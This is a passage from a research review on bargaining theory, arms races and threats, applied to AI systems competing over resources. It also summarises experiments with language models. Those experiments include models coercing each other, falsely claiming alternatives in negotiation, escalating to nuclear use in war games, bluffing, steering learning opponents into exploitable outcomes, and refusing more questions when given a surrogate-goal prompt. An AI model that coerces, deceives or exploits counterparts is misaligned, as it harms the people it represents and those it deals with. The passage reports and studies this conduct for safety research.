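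Meirowitz and colleagues then let the countries talk before making their demands. For a given level of arming, talks can make war less likely, partly by helping armed countries reach settlements. But this makes arming less risky, and in some cases the countries arm so much more that war becomes more likely overall. A mediator can avoid this problem, even one that has no information of its own and wants only to settle the current dispute.

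Talks are more promising when the main reason for arming is fear that the other side will arm. *Computing Equilibria of Semi-algebraic Economies Using Triangular Decomposition and Real Solution Classification* (2013) restates an arms-race game by Baliga and Sjöström in which neither country knows how much the other would have to spend on weapons. If being the only armed country is worth very little, there is an equilibrium in which talks almost always prevent the race. Most countries would then arm only because they expected the other to, so reassurance can work. Reassurance wouldn't help A and B, since each gains the same amount by arming whether or not the other arms.

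Even rivals that can see each other's weapons may not settle into a lasting peace. *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) models countries that choose their arms in each period, observe each other's choices and then decide whether to attack. If the losses from war are neither very small nor very large, two countries with matching arms generally can't stay at peace forever, because either could save money by arming slightly less without being attacked. Countries instead vary their arms unpredictably among low levels that invite attack, middle levels that deter attack and high levels suited to attacking.

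If these countries can sometimes sign a binding settlement, peace becomes more likely overall, but their arms levels vary more and war becomes more likely when they can't negotiate. They can even end up worse off, because they arm to improve their bargaining positions. Jackson and Morelli found that the pattern of wars and arms levels between 1816 and 2000 fits these predictions.

The proposals for making failure less harmful face a similar difficulty. If a simulated war spared A the 5 units it loses by striking, arming would be worthwhile at breakdown risks of up to 60%, rather than 36%. In later work on wars between states, Meirowitz, Morelli and their co-authors similarly concluded that interventions that make all wars less destructive can make conflict more likely, while raising the cost of arming can make destructive wars more likely. A simulated war would still be worth having once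 both sides had armed, but if they agreed to one before arming, they would also need a way to limit what they built.

### How the bargaining rule affects arming

The bargaining rule the parties expect to use also affects how much they arm. Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, model two sides that claim the same piece of land. Each side also has some land of its own and a supply of labour, which it can use to produce goods or guns. The sides first choose how many guns to build, a choice they can't undo or regulate by contract. They then either fight for all the disputed land, with odds that depend on their guns, or divide it by a rule that both expected from the start. Extra land is worth less to a side the more it has, so both prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble on everything.

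In this model, each side's fallback is its expected payoff from war. Its ideal payoff is what it would get if the other side received only its fallback. Anbarci and colleagues compare the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule with two others:

- Splitting the surplus gives both sides the same gain over their fallbacks.
- Equal sacrifice leaves both sides equally far below their ideal payoffs.

If the two sides are equal, they build the most guns under the split-the-surplus rule, fewer under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, and the fewest under the equal-sacrifice rule. Each side gets half the land under all three rules, so guns only take labour away from producing goods. Both sides are therefore best off under equal sacrifice and worst off under splitting the surplus.

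When the rule is to split the surplus, a gun directly increases its owner's share by improving the owner's fallback relative to the other side's. Under equal sacrifice, a gun helps only by changing the ideal payoffs. If one side's guns lower the other's fallback, the first side's ideal share grows, but that share would already include most of the land, so the extra land is worth little. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule combines the two effects.

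A simple version of the model illustrates the size of the difference. Suppose the whole prize is worth 100 to either side, and the value of a share is proportional to its square root, so half the prize is worth about 71. Each side's chance of winning a war equals the fraction of all guns it holds.

| Rule | Each side's spending on guns | Payoff after this spending |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the surplus | 25 | 46 |
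| Nash | 19 | 51 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 19 | 52 |
| Equal sacrifice | 14 | 56 |

Anbarci and colleagues left Nash's rule out of their main comparison because it was hard to analyse, but in their simulations it resembled the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, as it does here.

The ranking also holds when the sides are slightly unequal. In the simulations, only large differences between the sides changed the ranking, and in those cases there may be no rule that both sides prefer. Neither splitting the surplus nor the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule was ever best for both sides.

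Anbarci and colleagues see their result as a defence of norms against threats. Diplomats often condemn threats while their own governments keep arming. Although this looks hypocritical, their statements may still reduce how much everyone arms if they help to sustain a norm that gives little weight to threats. But the norm has to hold after the weapons are built. A side that secretly built more than the other would then prefer to split the surplus, and the model assumes that it can't insist on this. Two AI systems could meet this assumption if they had bound themselves to a rule before arming, but probably not if they armed first and met later.

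The three rules also don't remove the incentive to arm in the compute example. If payoffs can be transferred between the parties one for one, A's ideal payoff is the total minus B's fallback, so equal sacrifice and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule both give the same deal as splitting the surplus. To remove the incentive, A and B would have to change what counts as the fallback. If they used the equilibrium after failed talks, when neither would choose to strike, the ability to strike would earn nothing and neither would spend 3 units on it. Each would still have a reason to build weapons it would want to use, such as a way to seize the other's compute and gain more than it spends.

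Some rules encourage arming even more than Nash's does. Under the rule that Esteban and Sákovics propose, the parties divide everything in proportion to what each would get from a fight. Suppose two equal sides can transfer payoffs, war would destroy half of a prize worth 100, and each side's chance of winning again equals its share of all the guns. Each side then spends 12.5 on guns under Nash's rule and 25 under the proportional rule. Esteban and Sákovics dislike how Nash's rule moves the division towards an even split, but this also gives both sides less reason to arm.

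### When the parties also trade

*Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2017) adds trade to this kind of model. Two countries make different goods and can trade if they settle but not if they fight. The more their goods differ, the more they gain from trade. They make arms from the resource they are disputing. The table shows the share of its resource that each of two equal countries puts into arms, calculated from the model for moderate and large gains from trade.

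| What the countries expect | Moderate gains from trade | Large gains from trade |
|---|---|---|
| War | 50% | 50% |
| Splitting the surplus | 41% | 30% or none |
| Nash's rule | 37% | 14% |
| Equal sacrifice | 31% | None |

(The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one good can replace the other, is 3 in the middle column and 1.8 in the last.)

When trade is valuable enough, a country wouldn't want to take everything even if it could, because it would have nobody left to trade with. Its ideal payoff then no longer depends on how a war would go, so guns can't improve its deal under equal sacrifice. Splitting the surplus then has two equilibria, one with guns and one without. Nash's rule always leads to some arming, even when the gains from trade are large.

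This is encouraging for AI systems that have a lot to offer each other, but it applies to a single negotiation. Garfinkel and Syropoulos caution that countries that settle today may have to arm again before the next negotiation, whereas winning a war might eliminate the rival for good. If the countries care enough about the future, war can then be the better choice. *Bargaining versus Fighting* (Skaperdas, 2006) also emphasises long-term strategic considerations as a source of conflict. Two misaligned systems competing for permanent control would have the same reason to prefer one decisive fight to repeated arming.

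### Systems that reason alike

In all these models, each side takes the other's choice as given, but two AI systems that reason in similar ways might not. If A treats its own decision to arm as evidence that B will arm too (called decision correlation), it should compare the outcome where both arm with the one where neither does.

Suppose building threats uses no resources. A gets 55 units and B gets 45 if neither arms, compared with 54.5 and 45.5 if both do, so A holds back and B arms. Whenever every deal divides the same total, mutual arming that makes one side worse off must make the other better off. Correlation can therefore give both sides a reason to hold back only if arming wastes something. B has such a reason if building uses up more than half a unit, or if the chance of breakdown is above about 2%.

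These comparisons assume that each system is certain the other will make the same choice. Suppose instead that A's arming only makes it more likely that B arms. With a building cost of 3, A gains 4.5 units by arming and loses 8 if B arms, so A should not arm if doing so raises the probability that B arms by more than 4.5/8, or about 56 percentage points. The next table gives this threshold for three cases.

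| Case | A holds back above | B holds back above |
|---|---|---|
| Free weapons, talks never fail | 94 points | Never |
| Building costs 3, talks never fail | 56 points | 67 points |
| Building costs 3, 10% of talks fail | 35 points | 43 points |

Two copies of the same model might easily meet the last of these conditions. It is less clear that systems from different developers would, especially since A and B face different payoffs and so are solving slightly different problems. Timing also matters, because if A has already seen that B is armed, A's choice is no longer evidence about B's, and A gains by arming too.

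An agent has more reason to cooperate if many others reason as it does. Treutlein gives an example in which each agent has one of two goals, with equal probability. Each can cooperate, which is worth 2 to every agent, or act selfishly, which is worth 3 to itself and any others that share its goal and nothing to the rest. With only two agents, cooperating brings at most 4 and acting selfishly brings at least 4.5 on average, so acting selfishly is better even if their choices are perfectly correlated. With ten agents, cooperating can be better, because an agent gives up little compared with what it can expect to gain if the other nine cooperate too. An AI system that expected to meet many similar rivals might therefore refrain from arming even if it would have armed against just one.

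### Threats between agents that cannot talk

Correlation doesn't necessarily favour restraint. Treutlein uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's idea of a dependency equilibrium. This is a shared set of beliefs about what everyone will do, in which each agent's action has the highest expected payoff given what that action indicates about the others. Mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma can be a dependency equilibrium.

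Treutlein proves in two steps that the deal based on the threat point is also a dependency equilibrium:

1. No agent can do better than the deal by changing its action while the others carry out their threats. If A had such an action, it could have chosen it as its own threat. Its fallback would then have been better than the deal, and the bargaining rule never gives an agent less than its fallback. A would therefore have had a better threat available, which contradicts the definition of a threat point.
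2. Now suppose everyone believes that the deal is almost certain, but that there is a tiny chance that all of them are carrying out their threats. An agent that finds itself departing from the deal must conclude that it is in the second situation. By the first step, it does no better there than under the deal, so it has no reason to depart.

In the example, A could get at most 10 units if B struck, and B could get at most 0 if A struck, both far less than they would get from the deal.

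Treutlein also proves a more general theorem under which many other outcomes are dependency equilibria. If strikes are the feared alternative, the same argument supports any division of the 100 units that gives A at least 10, including both the 55 to 45 split without threats and a 90 to 10 split. Agents that reason alike would still need another way to choose among these divisions.

Treutlein doubts that agents would choose the deal based on threats. He has doubts about commitment and thinks rational agents should refuse coercion. The agents he writes about are also in distant parts of the universe and can never communicate, so they can't tell each other about threats.

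He doesn't consider the matter settled. These agents can't bargain openly either, but he still uses bargaining theory to work out what they might expect of each other. Threats could matter for the same reason, since an agent that can predict another's reasoning might also predict what it would threaten.

His doubts apply less to two AI systems on Earth, which could announce their threats and might be able to bind themselves more firmly than humans can. Treutlein's argument about coercion could still apply to them, but it would keep them from arming only if each system expected, before it started to build, that the other would refuse.

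## What experiments with language models show

Whether a threat is worth building depends on how the other side would respond, and theory alone can't settle that. Researchers can at least observe how today's language models respond, and have had them haggle over houses, schedule meetings and play out nuclear crises. They have also tried giving models a surrogate goal.

### Strong and weak fallbacks

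Nash's formula gives a better deal to the party with the better fallback. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models bargain this way over a house, with copies of the same model playing both sides. The seller would take no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. People with the same limits usually settled near the midpoint, $230,000. The models' prompt gave one side either a strong alternative to a deal and little time pressure, or a weak alternative and a lot of time pressure. The table shows the median price, in thousands of dollars, when the prompt also described the house and its neighbourhood.

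| Scenario | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong seller | 232.5 | 235 | 225 | 226.3 |
| Weak seller | 232.5 | 235 | 225 | 235 |
| Strong buyer | 230 | 235 | 225 | 235 |
| Weak buyer | 233.8 | 235 | 225 | 233.8 |

Nash's formula predicts that a strong seller gets a higher price than a weak one and that a strong buyer pays less. Of the eight comparisons, one matched this prediction, two went the opposite way and five showed no change. o4-mini got almost $9,000 more as a weak seller than as a strong one. Some models also claimed to have alternatives they didn't have. In negotiations without a strong or weak side, o4-mini did this 7% of the time, compared with 3% for people.

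These models were small and are now old. Shah and colleagues found that better models didn't negotiate any better. But *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which had models bargain over supply-chain contracts, found that more capable models secured more of the available surplus. The more capable models were also less likely to sign contracts that left them worse off than no deal, so they at least used their fallback as a lower limit.

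Many other experiments can't show whether a better fallback helps, because both sides get nothing if they fail to agree. This is true of the buyer and seller in *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) and of a game in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), in which two players each demand a share of 100 tokens. The game would be more informative if the players kept different numbers of tokens when they failed to agree.

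### Models that threaten each other

Threats between models can win concessions, but they can also prevent a deal. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models negotiate a meeting time for their users. When the prompt told one model to coerce the other, it got its preferred slot in 53.5% of runs, up from 2.7% in ordinary negotiations, but another 44.7% of runs ended without a deal. (The breakdown rate might have been lower with the usual limit of 12 turns instead of 8.) With the preferred slot scored as 1, an acceptable compromise as 0.5 and no deal as 0, the breakdowns cancelled most of the gain. Most breakdowns happened when the target was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which tended to offer a compromise while the other model tended to hold out for more.

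In the compute example, arming would have been a clear mistake for A if it had raised the risk of breakdown from 10% to anywhere near 45%.

Models differ in how readily they make threats. In *Coercion and deception in AI to AI management*, a model in charge of another had to respond when the other refused to do a task. Anthropic's models never escalated to threats, while all the models from other developers did. Calling the two models manager and subordinate, rather than peers, led to high levels of coercion from the other developers' models. These labels also made models more likely to suspect a test, so they might behave differently outside one. The difference between developers' models still supports DiGiovanni's doubt that capable agents would all arrive at the same bargaining policy.

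Negotiations also fail when no model has been told to coerce the other. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026), 330 of 1,080 negotiations between driving agents (31%) ended without agreement. Every failed negotiation included an escalating conflict, as did 2.7% of successful ones. This doesn't prove that escalation caused the failures, because agents whose demands are far apart have more to argue about. Some negotiations recovered after a hostile exchange when one agent acknowledged the other's point and lowered its bid.

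Language models rarely backed down in simulated nuclear crises. For *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games with versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2. After one model used tactical nuclear weapons, its opponent de-escalated in only 4 of 28 cases. Using the weapons did gain territory, so a model could benefit from escalating even though its opponent seldom backed down.

The models also took reputation into account. GPT-5.2 repeatedly signalled stronger action than it took, and Claude inferred that GPT-5.2 lacked resolve. This is roughly how Abreu and Pearce expect bargainers to learn whether an opponent is immovable. However, 28 cases are too few to compare the models with any confidence.

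Bluffing may be common in milder settings too. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) studied repeated prisoner's dilemmas involving people and AI. Players kept 94–98% of their promises to cooperate but carried out only about half of their threats to punish a partner who defected.

A model can also teach its opponent to give in. Segura et al. (2026) found in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* that, in games including Chicken, language-model agents could steer opponents that were still learning into outcomes the agents could exploit. Samin had much the same worry about agents that adjust their idea of fairness to the offers they receive.

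### Redirecting threats to burnt money

A surrogate goal would leave the threats in place but make them less harmful when talks fail. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the first experiment on the idea. They tried to make models respond to a threat to burn money exactly as they would to an equally expensive threat against the person they represented.

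The researchers used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company wants David, a restaurant owner, to buy a listing in its online directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spend money on spreading damaging rumours about his restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat that the model should ignore, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

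In early trials, the models' untrained responses to threats were sometimes odd. Some models never gave in, which would have made matching their responses trivial. Others, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. Oesterheld and colleagues wrote longer prompts to correct both problems, so the responses they then tried to match depended partly on those prompts.

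They compared four methods:

- **Simple prompting.** The prompt explains surrogate goals, tells the model to adopt one and gives examples of how to recognise the different kinds of threat.
- **Fine-tuning.** The researchers train the model further on examples of the desired behaviour. In the simplest version, they pair each surrogate threat with an answer that the model itself gave to the matching ordinary threat.
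- **Three steps.** A program first asks the model whether it faces a surrogate threat. If so, the program asks it in a new conversation to rewrite the threat as an ordinary one, and then asks for a response to the rewritten threat in a third conversation.
- **Three steps with a trained translator.** This is the same procedure, except that a fine-tuned model does the rewriting.

The three conversations have to be separate because a model that knew the threat was only to burn money might be less willing to give in. This is a version of the temptation to bargain harder when failure is less harmful. In the third conversation, the model sees only an ordinary threat, so if the first two steps worked perfectly, it would be as likely to give in as before.

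### How close the match was

For each scenario, Oesterheld and colleagues compared how often the original model gave in to the ordinary threat with how often the modified model gave in to the surrogate threat. They squared each difference and averaged the squares over the scenarios. If David's agent gave in to rumours 60% of the time and to burnt money 50% of the time, the squared difference for that scenario would be 0.01. An average of 0.001 would correspond to a typical gap of about 3 percentage points.

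Oesterheld and colleagues drew 20 answers for each threat, which gives only a rough estimate of how often a model gives in. If a model's true rate of giving in were 50% for both threats, chance alone would make the squared difference between the two sample rates average 0.025, about the same as a real gap of 16 percentage points would produce. They corrected for this, and the resulting estimate can be slightly negative when the two sets of answers are very close.

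Fine-tuning produced the closest match, followed closely by the three-step method, while simple prompting did much worse. Training a model on its own answers worked better than training it on answers from the more powerful GPT-4. The gap between the top two methods is weak evidence that fine-tuning is better, because the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. That model refused so many translation requests that they had three-step results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

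Even if A responds to surrogate threats almost as it does to real ones, B may still prefer real ones. In the version of the compute example where only B can strike, B gets 53 units from a strike threat if A gives in and 16 if A refuses. If A gives in to strike threats 80% of the time but to surrogate threats only 77% of the time, B expects 45.6 units from threatening a strike. It expects only 45.4 from the surrogate threat, even if it would lose nothing by carrying that threat out. B would have to predict A's responses very precisely to notice such a small gap, but a system that could run copies of A might. The direction of the gap also matters, and squaring the gap hides it. If A gave in more often to surrogate threats, B would switch to them but would also have more reason to make threats.

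### Side effects

A surrogate goal shouldn't change how an agent behaves when nobody is threatening it. An assistant that really cared about burnt money might waste its user's resources campaigning against an art installation that burns banknotes. Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 1,216 scenarios in which a model could prevent money from burning but faced no threat, and measured how much each method changed the model's choices.

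| Method | Approximate change in the chance of acting |
|---|---|
| Three steps | At most 1–5 points, depending on the model |
| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | Just over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | 9 points |
| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | More than 10 points |

The three-step method did best because a model that detects no surrogate threat answers the original question. Neither this method nor fine-tuning noticeably changed how models responded to ordinary threats or made them more likely to give in to pointless ones. Simple prompting changed responses to ordinary threats, and its effect on responses to pointless ones varied by model.

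Simple prompting also affected unrelated tasks. Claude 3 Opus did much worse on some standard tests, apparently because it refused to answer more questions. GPT-4's scores stayed about the same, but it refused far more often when asked whether it agreed with various statements. The other methods had little or no effect on test scores.

Overall, the results favour the three-step method, at least for models from 2023 and 2024. Newer models might follow a simple prompt much better, so the ranking could change. The finding that a program can give a model a surrogate goal without changing much else seems more likely to last.

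The experiment tested only the agent being threatened. No threatener had to decide whether to believe in the surrogate goal, or whether to threaten to burn money rather than to cause real harm. Because the agent responds equally to both threats, a threatener has no reason to switch. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less willing to give in to ordinary threats, but didn't test this. They also propose measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat.

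The models could only give in or refuse, which made translation easy. A real business could answer a negative advertising campaign with positive advertisements, but the equivalent response to burnt money is unclear. Threats between AI systems could also involve third parties. Striking a data centre might draw its other users into the dispute, while burning money would not.

### Commitments that exist only as text

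In the theory, threats depend on commitment, but the models in these experiments can't bind themselves or inspect what the other side has done. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) includes a version of its games in which the other party has signed a legally binding contract. The contract is a sentence in the prompt, which the model can't verify. This setup can test whether a model responds sensibly to a commitment it believes in, but not whether two models could create one.

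*A high-level model of AI bargaining* assumes instead that every commitment is fully credible. DiGiovanni doesn't expect less reliable commitments to change which remedies look promising, but none of these experiments tests that. In a closer test, each model would write a bargaining program that the other model's program could read, and both programs would then run unchanged. If the models wrote programs with incompatible demands, that would be some evidence for the clashes DiGiovanni fears.

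The goals also come from the prompt. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (2025) prompts a threatening agent to take 25 units of a shared resource every month, destroy the whole supply if anyone objects, and never negotiate. An agent that carries out this threat is following instructions, so its behavior provides little evidence about whether a system with its own goals would do the same.

The models in these experiments have little at stake, and their behaviour can depend on how researchers describe the situation. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) used a crisis game in which only one of two countries has nuclear weapons. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. A model that launches a strike in the game might refuse if the decision were real, or it might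 refuse only when the question looks like one it should refuse.

### Planned tests for careless commitments

The Center on Long-Term Risk will look for models that endorse commitments ruling out safe Pareto improvements, including when a user asks for such a commitment. It will also test whether models fail to suggest an improvement that would clearly help, and whether they can recognise one, reason correctly about the other side's incentives and tell settled questions from disputed ones. The Center also wants to know whether a model facing a high-stakes decision looks into safe Pareto improvements before committing, if it has the time and tools.

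Researchers plan to start with ordinary chats, move on to negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents, and then use richer simulations such as Welfare Diplomacy, a variant of the board game Diplomacy. They would also test whether models do better when the prompt includes material on the subject. The Center expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes negotiations, and it doesn't know how well results from current models will apply to later ones.

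Progress has been slow. In its *Summer Update 2026*, the Center reported that it had posted a brief account of its first tests of the commitments models are willing to make. It was also building a benchmark of how well models understand and reason about the subject, but had very few people to do the work. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning*, proposes a workflow for the next tests and roughly describes what should count as an unambiguous failure. Defining failure may be the hardest part, because researchers still disagree about when an agent should accept a safe Pareto improvement, so a model that turns one down isn't necessarily making a mistake.
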